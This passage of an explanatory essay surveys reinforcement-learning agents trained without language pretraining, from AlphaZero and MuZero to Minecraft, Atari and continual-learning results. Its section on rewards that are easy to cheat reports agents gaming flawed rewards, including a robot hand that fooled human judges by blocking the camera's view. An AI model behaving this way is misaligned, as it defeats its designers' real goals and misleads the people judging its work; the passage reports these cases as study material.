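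How much experience an agent needs depends on how much structure the world has and how much of that structure the agent already knows or can exploit. Theorists can calculate the amount for the corridor because they have a complete description of it. Nobody has such a description of an office, a hospital or a research laboratory, so nobody can calculate how much experience an agent would need to learn to work in one, or how far a built-in rule or a library of human writing would reduce that amount. The calculation is harder still if Sutton's own "big world hypothesis" is right that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, because an agent would then have to keep learning for as long as it operates.

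Dates are even harder to predict, since they also depend on money, computing power and when someone has the right idea. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, has guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

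## What agents trained by reinforcement learning have achieved

Theory does not settle how much experience an agent needs, so the only figures come from agents that people have trained. Most of the famous ones date from before 2025, but they are still the main support for the idea that a system with no language pretraining could become general.

### AlphaZero and learning from self-play

In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, which first learned from records of human games, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, David Silver recalls that the 37th move of the second game looked so strange that players suspected an operator error. AlphaGo's successors learned without human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver,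 Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search that explores possible continuations of a game. Given a position, the network assigns each move a probability and estimates the position's value, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The network starts with random parameters, so AlphaZero plays its first games almost at random.

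Suppose a position has two legal moves, and the network gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. The search then simulates 800 lines of play. At each turn, a simulation follows the move with the highest score under a rule of roughly this form:

$$\text{score}(a)=Q(a)+1.25\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

Here $P(a)$ is the network's probability for move $a$, $N$ is the number of simulations so far, $N(a)$ is how many of them chose $a$, and $Q(a)$ is the average value of the positions those simulations reached. For example, after 100 simulations the search might have tried A 90 times, with an average value of 0.1, and B 10 times, with an average of 0.5. A would then score 0.21 and B 0.73, so the next simulation would try B. If B kept doing well, the full 800 simulations might include 200 of A and 600 of B. AlphaZero would turn these counts into new probabilities, 0.25 and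 0.75, and use them to pick its move.

The search has now corrected the network's first guess, and the correction becomes training data. AlphaZero plays both sides until the game ends with a result $z$ (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss). It then adjusts the network to reduce

$$(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $v$ is the network's value, $\mathbf{p}$ its probabilities and $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ the search's probabilities. The last term keeps the parameters $\theta$ small. If the network had valued the position at 0.1 and the player went on to win, the first term is 0.81. The second term falls from 1.26 to 0.56 as the network's probabilities move from 0.8 and 0.2 to the search's 0.25 and 0.75. The improved network plays the next games, which makes the search stronger, which in turn gives the network better targets.

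AlphaZero's designers supplied the rules, a board layout suited to the network, and the search method. They used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips (TPUs) to play the training games and 64 newer ones to train the network. AlphaZero surpassed Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, which would have taken a single chip more than two years. The full chess run used 44 million games. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many.

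In 100-game matches, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none against the chess program Stockfish, and won 90 and lost 8 against Elmo, a champion shogi program. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second while Stockfish examined 70 million, so its network was evidently much better at choosing which lines to examine. Critics complained that a fixed minute per move and a small memory had handicapped Stockfish. In a 1,000-game rematch with fairer settings, published in Science in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

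Self-play can also go beyond human knowledge. In an account that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, Silver says that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, first rediscovered the corner sequences that Go players had refined over thousands of years. Later in its 40 days of training, it replaced some of them with sequences of its own, which professionals now study.

The training procedure is general, but nothing AlphaZero learned about one game helped it with another, because Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on RL in games, points out that a network trained for chess can't play Go well.

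### MuZero learns the rules it plans with

AlphaZero's search needs the exact rules of the game to work out the board position after each move it considers. Most real tasks don't have such precise rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which learns a model to use in place of the rules.

One part of MuZero turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers, the hidden state. Another part takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. A third gives move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does. The tree search runs on hidden states. In training, MuZero predicts five steps ahead along recorded games, and the training procedure adjusts all three parts so that the predicted rewards, values and moves match what the game and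 the search produced. The hidden state doesn't have to look like the board, and the model can leave out details that don't affect the reward or the next move.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. On 57 Atari video games, its median score was about 20 times that of human testers after 20 billion frames of each game, or more than ten years of continuous play. The training run took 12 hours. A version that reused old experience reached a median of about seven times the human level with 200 million frames per game, or 39 days of play.

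An agent's median score across many games can hide total failure at some of them. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) lists MuZero's scores at 200 million frames next to a human gamer's. MuZero scored 0 at Pitfall, where the human scored 6,464, and 100 at Private Eye, where the human scored 69,571. In games like these, an agent has to do many things right before it receives any reward, so trial and error gives it little to learn from.

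MuZero's designers also give it some help by listing the legal moves in the actual position, though not in the positions it simulates. The 2019 version didn't handle games with hidden cards, such as poker, and its model assumed that each action has only one possible outcome. Because MuZero learns the rules, people don't have to write them into the search, but it still has to practice on the real game for billions of frames.

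### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

In 2019, the RL system OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2, a team video game with hidden information and long matches. It had trained for ten months and played about 45,000 years of games against itself. It learned without records of human games, but its designers wrote detailed rewards for intermediate successes and scripted some decisions, such as which items to buy. The program received the state of the game as numbers instead of reading the screen, and its matches allowed only 17 of more than 100 characters.

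DeepMind's AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players at StarCraft II, a strategy game. It started by imitating 971,000 human games, which its developers reported were critical to its performance. AlphaStar is therefore good evidence for reinforcement learning on top of imitation, which is also how developers train LLMs, but weak evidence for learning from scratch.

### DreamerV3: one set of settings for 150 tasks

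RL algorithms have usually needed experts to retune them for each new kind of task. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, published in Nature, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) tested whether one algorithm could learn many kinds of tasks without retuning. Their algorithm, DreamerV3, learned more than 150 tasks from scratch, including Atari games, 3D mazes, simulated robot control and Minecraft.

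DreamerV3 has a world model, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. All three are neural networks that learn while the agent plays. The world model compresses each image into a short code and keeps a running memory of past codes and actions. It uses that memory to predict the next code, the reward and whether the episode will continue. During training, it also rebuilds the original image from the code, which forces the code to keep most of what is in the image.

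The actor learns entirely from imagined sequences. Each sequence starts from a moment in the agent's stored experience. The actor chooses an action, the world model predicts the result, and this repeats for about 15 steps. The critic estimates the reward that would follow the last step, so the actor can learn to take later rewards into account. Training then makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than the critic predicted, and less likely if they led to less. In the real game, the actor chooses actions without the tree search that AlphaZero and MuZero use.

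Hafner and colleagues tested which training signals matter to DreamerV3 by turning some of them off. Its performance depended mainly on learning to reconstruct images and much less on learning to predict rewards. If that holds more widely, it would help this approach, because images are much more plentiful than rewards.

Using one set of settings was difficult because rewards vary so much in size. In one game a success might be worth 1 point, and in another 1,000, so a setting that suits one can ruin learning in the other. DreamerV3 passes large numbers through the function

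$$\operatorname{symlog}(x)=\operatorname{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1),$$

which turns 1 into 0.69 and 1,000 into 6.9. It also scales down large total rewards but never scales up small ones, since that would amplify noise when rewards are rare. With these and a few similar techniques, DreamerV3 beat PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, in every group of tasks, and it matched or beat most specialised algorithms. (On a test that allows only two hours of play per Atari game, the specialised EfficientZero remained ahead.) The settings weren't entirely fixed, because the team chose how often the agent should retrain on stored experience to suit each benchmark. More importantly, each task got a new agent that started from nothing. Hafner and colleagues mention a single world model for many tasks only as future work.

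### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft puts each player in a new, randomly generated 3D world. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, turn it into planks and a crafting table, make a wooden pickaxe, mine stone for a better one, and then find iron to make a pickaxe that can mine diamond. Experienced players take about 20 minutes. DreamerV3 was the first program to get a diamond without human examples or a researcher-designed sequence of lessons. All ten training runs found at least one within 100 million steps, each using a single graphics chip (GPU) for nine days. None of the three other RL algorithms tested found any. At the game's 20 steps a second, 100 million steps is about 58 days of play, though the DreamerV3 paper puts it at about 100.

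Finding at least one diamond in 58 days of play is an undemanding standard. The 2023 preprint by Hafner and colleagues reports that the agents obtained diamonds in 0.4% of episodes at the end of training. An episode lasts up to 30 minutes, so that is about one diamond for every 125 hours of play.

The researchers also made the game easier to learn. Players normally break a block by holding down the mouse button. Getting wood from a tree takes 60 steps of this, so an agent that picked at random from DreamerV3's 25 actions would succeed about once in $10^{84}$ tries. (Hafner and colleagues assume 400 steps, which makes the chance far smaller.) The researchers therefore made blocks break within a few steps. They also let the agent craft an item with a single action instead of dragging materials around a menu, and gave it the contents of its inventory as numbers.

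Hafner and colleagues defend the faster block breaking by arguing that holding a button down isn't what makes Minecraft interesting. That's fair, but the rewards matter more. The agent received a point for each of 12 items on the way to the diamond, including the diamond itself. DreamerV3 uses a discount factor of 0.997 per step, so a reward 1,000 steps away is worth about 5% of its full value. A diamond 24,000 steps away, about 20 minutes of play, would be worth roughly $10^{-31}$ of its full value at the start, too little to guide the agent if it were the only reward. The list of rewarded items therefore gave the agent much of its plan for reaching the diamond.

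In Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft*, Jeff Clune, a computer scientist outside the project, calls the result a major step forward and names killing the Ender Dragon, the game's hardest monster, as an even bigger target.

### Learning Minecraft from recorded play

Clune had already worked on a different approach at OpenAI, *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022), which kept the ordinary mouse and keyboard and learned from recordings of people playing Minecraft. Online videos don't record which keys the players pressed, so the team paid contractors to play for about 2,000 hours and recorded their key presses and mouse movements. They trained a network on these recordings to infer a player's actions from the images before and after, and used it to label 70,000 hours of online video. A second network then learned from the labelled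 video to predict what a player would do next, much as an LLM predicts the next piece of text.

This imitator could chop down trees and occasionally make a crafting table. Baker and colleagues trained it further on videos of the early game, and then with RL, rewarding each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. After about 1.3 million ten-minute episodes, or 25 years of play, it got diamonds in almost 20% of episodes and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human contractors with the same goal managed 15% and 12%.

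In Video PreTraining, a Minecraft agent learned to imitate human players before RL training. When the same RL training started from a network with random parameters, the agent earned almost no reward and never reliably collected wood. Video PreTraining used no language pretraining, so it counts as non-LLM, but it is strong evidence that an agent needs either human examples or a simplified game. Skills learned by imitation were also easily lost. When the team removed a penalty that kept the agent close to the original imitator, the agent forgot later skills while it was still practising early ones.

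Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 learned to play Minecraft from recordings alone. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a world model on 2,541 hours of contractors' play, had the agent imitate useful parts of the recordings, and then improved it by RL inside the world model. The agent played the real game only during testing, when it followed a fixed list of subtasks that the researchers had written. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of 60-minute episodes and got a diamond in 0.7%.

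| System | Practice and human data | Controls | Training hardware | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video PreTraining (2022) | 70,000 hours of web video, then 25 years of practice | Ordinary mouse and keyboard | 720 GPUs for 9 days | Almost 20% of 10-minute episodes |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | No human play; 58 days of practice | 25 simplified actions, faster block breaking | 1 GPU for 9 days | 0.4% of 30-minute episodes |
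| Dreamer 4 (2025) | 2,541 hours of recorded play; no practice in the game | Ordinary mouse and keyboard | 256 to 1,024 TPUs | 0.7% of 60-minute episodes |

The success rates in the last column aren't directly comparable, because the episodes and controls differ. But no system in the table achieved more than a minimal success rate with ordinary controls and no human data.

Dreamer 4 provides some evidence that world models are a better basis for agents than language pretraining. The team also trained an agent based on Gemma 3, an open Google model that learned from text and images, on the relevant parts of the same recordings. It made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. Even before any practice in imagination, Dreamer 4's world model was a better starting point for imitation than Gemma 3, which had used far more data and computing power. The comparison covers one game and one open model from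 2025, so it shows only that predicting video can teach useful things about acting that this amount of text and images did not.

### Craftax, a faster open-ended world

Minecraft runs slowly, so experiments in it take a long time. In 2024 Michael Matthews and colleagues released Craftax, a two-dimensional game with gathering and crafting like Minecraft's and dungeons like those of older computer games. It runs entirely on a GPU, so an agent can take a billion steps in under an hour. On the smaller version, Craftax-Classic, a standard RL algorithm trained from scratch for a billion steps earns about 90% of the maximum reward.

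Agents can also learn Craftax-Classic from much less experience. In 2025 a Google DeepMind team led by Antoine Dedieu trained an agent from scratch using a learned world model. After a million steps, it earned more than two thirds of the maximum reward, while expert human players average 65%. The full version of Craftax is much harder, and the standard algorithms that Matthews and colleagues tried made little progress past its early stages, even with a billion steps.

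*SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) got further with an LLM, which reads the game's manual and proposes skills, each with its requirements and effects. Making an iron pickaxe, for example, requires a table, a furnace, a stone pickaxe and enough wood, iron and coal. A symbolic planner puts the skills in order, and RL trains a policy for each one. The LLM then compares its description of a skill with successful attempts and corrects it, for instance if the pickaxe needs more iron than the description lists.

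SCALAR collected diamonds in 88.2% of attempts on Craftax-Classic, 1.9 times the rate of the best alternative tested. On the full game, it reached the Gnomish Mines, one of the deeper levels, in 9.1% of attempts, while the earlier methods never reached them. SCALAR also relied on the simulator's ability to save the game at the point where a new skill begins and restart from there, so the agent didn't have to repeat the earlier steps.

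Without the LLM, people would have had to write the skills and rewards, as they did for Minecraft. SCALAR is therefore evidence for combining LLMs with RL. Zabounidis and colleagues argue that LLMs are good at planning but poor at low-level control, and that RL has the opposite strengths. They cite a 2024 study in which LLM agents crafted complex items more than half the time when they could write code that called high-level commands, and never when they had to control each movement. Those agents are two years old, so the study is weak evidence about current LLMs.

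### Learning a new task within minutes

In all these examples, the agent has to start from nothing on each new task. DeepMind's XLand project tried to train a single agent for many tasks in a 3D playground where software generates the landscape, the objects and the goal, so the supply of tasks is practically unlimited. In 2021 the team reported that agents trained for 200 billion steps each, across 3.4 million different tasks, could make some progress on nearly every new task that was possible for a person. They relied partly on general behaviour such as trying things out and moving objects around until something worked.

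A DeepMind team added hidden rules to the tasks for its Adaptive Agent, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). For example, the goal might be to hold a purple pyramid in a room that contains no pyramid, only a yellow cube, a black ball and some other objects. The cube and the ball turn into a pyramid when they touch, but the agent doesn't know this. It gets several trials in the same room, which resets after each one. On the first trial, it might push objects together until a pyramid appears. On the second, a good agent goes straight to the cube and the ball.

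The agent's weights don't change between trials, but its large memory, built on the same kind of network as LLMs, carries over what it saw on earlier trials. RL trained it to maximise its total reward across all trials, which encourages early experiments that lead to more reward later. An automatic curriculum chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent's current level. On new tasks that the researchers had designed by hand, the agent improved over a few trials about as quickly as human players.

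The agent trained in XLand has come closer than any other RL agent without language pretraining to the efficiency standard for general intelligence, which requires a system to learn as quickly as people do. However, it learns quickly only on new tasks that XLand can generate, which have the same objects, physics and way of stating goals as its training, and that training took billions of steps. Human players had never seen XLand before, and they can also do unrelated tasks such as cooking dinner. Chollet's definition of intelligence counts prior experience against a system, so the agent's quick adaptation looks much less impressive by that measure.

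An LLM also adapts to a new task using text it has just read, without changing its weights. The Adaptive Agent shows that this ability doesn't require language if the training tasks are varied enough.

### A learning rule that a computer discovered

People designed the learning rules for all of these agents, just as they designed Q-learning. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Nature, 2025), a Google DeepMind team led by Junhyuk Oh, with Silver as a co-author, instead had a computer find the rule, which they called DiscoRL.

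In DiscoRL, a neural network replaces the learning rule. It takes in a stretch of an agent's experience, including the agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and produces targets for the agent to move towards. Some of the predictions have no meaning fixed in advance, so the network can develop its own equivalent of a value estimate. A population of agents then learns many games using the current rule. The system measures how much reward they collect, calculates how a small change to the rule would have affected that reward, and adjusts the rule accordingly. Many rounds of this produce a rule that trains agents well.

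DiscoRL found a learning rule by training agents on 57 Atari games, and that rule beat every existing rule on those games, including MuZero's. It also beat several leading algorithms on games not used in the search. A later rule, found with a wider range of games, did even better on unfamiliar games. This suggests that more computing power and more varied environments may produce better rules with less human ingenuity.

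DiscoRL transfers a way of learning from game to game, but each new agent still starts with random parameters and needs millions of frames to become competent. The researchers also fixed the general form of the agent and chose the games. DiscoRL could make learning from scratch more efficient, but agents would still need an environment to practise in.

### Fast simulators and clear scores

All of these agents learned in computer-simulated worlds that score performance, or from recordings of them. A simulator can run thousands of copies of a game at once, faster than real time, and restart any of them at any time. If a job takes an hour and an agent needs about 1.3 million attempts, as many as Video PreTraining had in its RL stage, one copy working in real time would need about 150 years. A thousand copies would need less than two months. That is practical for a job that takes place entirely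 in software and where mistakes are harmless, but not for nursing patients or running a school.

RL has worked outside games, but the clearest successes still involve a simulator to practise in and a precisely defined goal. Dharna and colleagues mention an agent that controlled the plasma in a fusion reactor. It practised in a physics simulator before its designers let it control the real machine, and they could state exactly what shape and position the plasma should have.

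A learned world model might replace a simulator where none exists, which is part of Dreamer 4's appeal for robotics. A person playing inside its world model completed 14 of 16 Minecraft tasks, such as building a wall. But the model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and inventory items sometimes changed by themselves. Hafner and colleagues also trained a world model on robot recordings, and it predicted the effects of new movements convincingly. They didn't test whether an agent trained inside it could control a real robot.

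Clear scores are at least as hard to provide. Dharna and colleagues describe RL agents that exploited flaws in their rewards, including one that sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to fake success. A chess reward for winning has no such flaw, because winning is the goal. A score for running a business or teaching a class has to approximate what people want, and an agent that practises millions of times will probably find where the approximation fails.

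## Where learning from scratch breaks down in controlled tests

Designers gave the agents that mastered Go and found diamonds in Minecraft nearly every advantage they could. In other experiments, researchers remove these advantages one at a time by cutting an agent's practice to two hours, giving it levels it has never played, placing the first reward many steps away, or changing the task while the agent is still learning. People can handle all of these conditions, so a system that couldn't would fall well short of general intelligence.

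### Two hours of practice

In 2015 DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) learned 49 Atari games from the screen and the score, and did about as well as a professional games tester. It used Q-learning, as in the corridor example, with a neural network in place of the list of estimates. The network took in the last few screens and estimated the value of each joystick action. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* explains how the team compared scores across games:

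$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{\text{agent}-\text{random play}}{\text{human tester}-\text{random play}}$$

An agent that plays at random gets 0, and one that matches the tester gets 1.

The human tester had practised each game for about two hours. DQN played 200 million frames of each, which is 926 hours, or more than 38 days, at 60 frames a second. Some later agents used 100 billion frames, which *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) converts to 52.7 years of play.

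The Atari 100K benchmark gives agents roughly the human tester's practice time. An agent may take 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. It acts once every four frames, so it gets 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes of play, per game. DQN had 500 times as much.

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, a version of MuZero that was the first agent to beat the tester on average on this benchmark. MuZero does badly with so little practice. It learns its model of the game only from rewards, values and move choices, and a reward is a single number that is often zero. EfficientZero also compares the hidden state it predicted with the one it computes from the next real screen, so every step corrects hundreds of numbers instead of one. It predicts the total reward over the next few steps instead of the reward at each step, because it is easy to predict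 that a Pong player who stands still will miss the ball but hard to predict on which frame. EfficientZero's normalised scores had a mean of 1.94 and a median of 1.09, against 2.20 and 0.96 for DQN with 500 times as much data.

Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, reached about the same level with an agent called BBF, which doesn't plan ahead with a model. BBF learns more from each moment of play by adjusting its network more often. DQN adjusted its network once every four actions, while BBF uses stored experience to adjust its network eight times after every action. So much repetition normally makes a network fit its earliest experience too closely, so BBF partly resets its network about every five and a half minutes of play. It resets the last layers completely and moves the others halfway towards random values. It relearns quickly because it keeps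 its stored experience.

An agent can average above the human level and still play some games very badly. At Boxing, the human tester scored 12.1 and BBF scored 85.8, a normalised score of 7.1. At Seaquest, a submarine game, the tester scored 42,055 and BBF scored 1,233, or 0.03 when normalised. The mean of the two normalised scores is 3.6, where 1 is the human level. Schwarzer and colleagues prefer the mean of the middle half of all scores, which is 1.05 for BBF and 1.02 for EfficientZero. BBF beat the tester at 12 of the 26 games. At Private Eye, a detective game where MuZero had also failed, BBF scored 40.5, compared with 24.9 for random play.

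In 2022 a DeepMind team trained an agent that outscored the human tester in all 57 games of the standard Atari collection, using 390 million frames of each game, or about 75 days of play. When Schwarzer and colleagues wrote their paper on the agent BBF, no one had come close to that result with two hours of play per game. Newer general-purpose methods don't necessarily do better with so little practice. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports mean normalised scores of 0.93 for the algorithm it is named after and 1.25 for DreamerV3, while BBF's mean was 2.25. But BBF's designers developed it for this two-hour benchmark.

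The two-hour limit is also unfair to the agents, because the human tester already knew what ladders, keys and enemies were. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured how much such knowledge helps. They had people play a simple platform game and versions of it in which meaningless textures hid the objects or familiar things behaved in unfamiliar ways. The time people needed rose from about two minutes to more than 20. An agent that learns from scratch always plays something like the scrambled version. Researchers took about eight years of mostly incremental improvements to cut the practice agents need from 38 days to two hours, so the need for so much practice looks largely like an engineering problem. The games where BBF still fails are harder to explain that way. In Private Eye, for example, an agent hardly ever finds a reward to learn from.

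### Bigger networks

LLM developers have relied on larger networks to get better results, but in RL, enlarging the network has often made an agent worse. When Schwarzer and colleagues widened the network of BBF's predecessor, its performance peaked at one to two times the original width and then fell sharply. BBF kept improving until its network was four times the original width, and it did about as well at eight times.

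In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) widened BBF's network from about 39 million parameters to 210 million, and its middle-half score fell from 0.84 to 0.72. Their baseline is lower than the published one because they made two adjustments per action instead of eight to save computing power. They then trained five separate networks of the original size, 195 million parameters in all, and averaged their estimates, which raised the score to 0.96. An agent that always follows its highest estimate will often follow an error, and averaging helps because separate networks make different errors. The five networks used about 8 times as much computing power as BBF, and the single large network used about 14 times as much.

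Training a network with RL is harder than training it to predict fixed text. An RL agent learns partly from its own estimates of future reward, which change as it learns, and its behaviour determines what it sees next. In simulated control tasks, *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that large networks with all their connections gradually stopped learning, while equally large ones with many connections missing kept learning without resets.

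The largest gains came when researchers gave the network a more stable target. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025), Kevin Wang and colleagues trained simulated robots without rewards or human examples. The network was given a situation, an action and a possible later situation, and learned to predict whether the later one came from the same run. An agent can then reach a goal by choosing the action that the network scores as most likely to lead there. Most RL networks have two to five layers. Wang and colleagues used up to 1,024 and improved performance by a factor of 2 to 50, depending on the task. A simulated humanoid with 4 layers threw itself at the goal, while one with 16 layers walked upright.

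This is good evidence that RL can benefit from scale, and that the earlier failures had more to do with how people trained the networks than with trial and error itself. It is weaker evidence that scale will be enough, because several standard RL algorithms in the same experiments stopped improving at about four layers, and the robots had fast simulators that supplied as much experience as they needed.

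### New levels of the same game

Researchers test most Atari agents on the same game the agents trained on, so a high score could come from memorising it. To measure this, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI built CoinRun (2018), a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, and software can generate any number of levels. Agents trained on a fixed set of fewer than 4,000 levels did much better on those levels than on new ones, and some of the gap remained even with 16,000 training levels.

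They then built Procgen, a collection of 16 games of this kind, and found the same pattern in almost all of them. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In many of the games, once the set was large enough, adding levels also improved the agents' scores on the training levels. That makes sense if the agents had switched from memorising levels to learning the game. In another test, agents that met the levels in the same order every time got further and further, but tests on levels in a random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general.

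Larger networks also did better on new levels, as do agents with more varied training. Adaptive Agent, which learned new tasks in XLand about as fast as people did, had practised on an enormous range of generated tasks. More varied training therefore reliably fixes this failure, as long as somebody can write software to generate the variety.

Nobody can write a generator for every situation a general agent will meet, though, and even a good one can leave out something important. In the original CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right of the level. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on many such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents ran skilfully past it to the end of the level, because they had learned to go right, which in training always led to the coin. Putting the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels made the mistake much less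 common, but the designers had to know in advance that the coin's position would matter.

A person who had played the original levels might make the same mistake once, but would probably stop at the coin on the next try because they had seen coins in other games. Transferring knowledge from other games looks much less like an engineering problem than generalizing from one generated level to the next.

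### Rewards that are hard to find

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player earns no points until they climb ladders, cross a rope and avoid a rolling skull to reach a key. An agent that presses buttons at random will almost never reach the key, and until it does, it gets no reward to learn from. The 2015 DQN scored 0, and the human tester scored more than 4,000.

A common remedy is to reward the agent for seeing something new. This can help a good deal, but Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and colleagues noticed that such agents tend to lose track of promising places. An agent explores part of a corridor until the novelty there runs out, goes elsewhere, and later has no reason to return and finish. Even if it tries to return, its random exploratory actions can take it off course.

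The Go-Explore algorithm (2019) keeps an archive of places it has reached in a game. It shrinks each screen to a tiny grey image and treats screens whose images match as the same place. It picks a place from the archive, choosing rarely visited ones more often, returns there by restoring a saved state of the game, and explores at random from there. It adds any new place to the archive, along with the moves that led to it. Once the search finds a good route, a neural network learns to play it reliably when the game is less predictable.

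Go-Explore averaged about 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, several times the previous best. When given simple knowledge of the game, such as which room the character was in, it averaged about 650,000. Its best run reached almost 18 million, compared with a human record of 1.2 million at the time. However, it relied on returning to saved game states, which isn't possible in a kitchen or a laboratory. In a later version, described in Nature in 2021, the agent learned to get back to earlier states by playing the game.

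*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) reports large gains without restoring saved states. Its agent, Wayfarer, teaches itself longer skills, called options. An option is a way of behaving plus a rule for when to stop, such as "cross the room until you reach the ladder". Wayfarer learns features of the game that have similar values in situations close together in time. The features that change most slowly tend to separate regions joined by a narrow passage, such as two rooms with one door. For each of these features, the agent learns one option that increases the feature's value and another that decreases it, which gives it skills for moving between rooms.

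An agent that chooses among such skills needs far fewer decisions to reach a distant key. Wayfarer used the same settings for ten especially difficult Atari games and set the record on them among agents that learn from one continuous stream of play. Its largest gains came in games such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

Rewarding novelty can also distract an agent. In an account that Dharna and colleagues collected, Peter Whidden describes training an agent to play Pokémon Red by rewarding it for every screen that differed enough from earlier ones. The agent quickly found its way out of the starting room but then stayed in the first town, where animated water and flowers, along with people walking about, kept producing slightly new screens. Earning rewards there was easier than travelling to the next town. Raising the threshold for what counted as new fixed the problem.

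Wayfarer's designers anticipated a similar problem. They trained part of the network to work out from the screens which actions the agent had taken, and built the slow features from that part. This favours things the agent can affect over passing traffic or a countdown timer. Exploration therefore seems to have several good partial solutions, though the evidence for all of them comes mainly from games, where an agent can die thousands of times without harm.

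### Rewards that are easy to cheat

An agent may earn a lot of reward without doing what its designers wanted. In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat race that gives points for hitting targets along the course. As Dharna and colleagues retell it, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% higher than human players.

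Having a person judge the result may not solve the problem, because an agent can learn to mislead the judge. In another case from the same collection, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and chose the clips in which it seemed closer to grasping an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The team solved this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

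In 2022, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt tested whether more capable agents make such mistakes less often, by training agents of different ability on nine slightly wrong rewards in four simulated settings. The more capable agents often earned more of the stated reward but did worse on the real goal, and in some cases performance on the real goal dropped suddenly as ability increased. In one setting, a traffic controller was meant to reduce average journey times but was rewarded for the average speed of the cars. Less capable agents improved both. More capable ones stopped cars from joining the motorway, so that those already on it drove fast while the others waited.

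Dharna and colleagues argue that models pretrained on internet data also cheat in this way, and that their greater abilities can make the cheating worse. But an agent trained from scratch can learn what its designers want only from the reward, while an LLM has also been trained on a great deal of text about what a race is for. Engineers can repair each bad reward once they notice it, as they did with the flowers and the robot hand, but no general method exists for writing a reward that stays right however good the agent becomes. For open-ended jobs, finding such a method seems to require a new idea.

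### Losing the ability to learn

A general agent would also have to keep learning for years. The usual worry is catastrophic forgetting, when training on new things destroys what a network learned before. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues, 2024) examines a different failure, in which a network gradually becomes unable to learn anything new.

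In one experiment, a network learned to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses, then another two, such as stop signs and school buses, and so on for thousands of pairs. The tasks were about equally hard, so any decline in accuracy had to come from the network. It classified up to 88% of new pictures correctly on the early tasks, but by the 2,000th it did little or no better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers and can only add up weighted pixels.

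The same thing happened in RL. A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk with PPO while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. It did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. When the friction was held constant, the ant improved for about 3 million steps, then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. Learning can therefore destroy an agent's ability to learn even when the task stays the same, perhaps because the agent's changing behaviour keeps changing what it sees.

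Inside the failing networks, most of the units (the artificial neurons) had become inactive, and many of the rest did nearly the same job as one another. A new network starts with random weights, and this variety gives training something to work with. Ordinary training uses the variety up and never replaces it. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, trains the network as usual but keeps replacing a few of its least useful units with new random ones. It measures the usefulness of a unit by a running average of

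$$|h|\sum_k |w_k|,$$

where $h$ is the unit's output and the $w_k$ are the weights on its outgoing connections. If two units each have outgoing weights of 0.3 and 0.1, and their typical outputs are 0.5 and 0.01, their scores are 0.2 and 0.004. The second unit contributes almost nothing, so the algorithm would replace it first. The new unit gets random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so at first it has no effect on what the network already does. The algorithm then protects it from replacement for a while, to give it time to become useful. In a layer of 512 units, the team's settings replaced about one unit every 200 updates.

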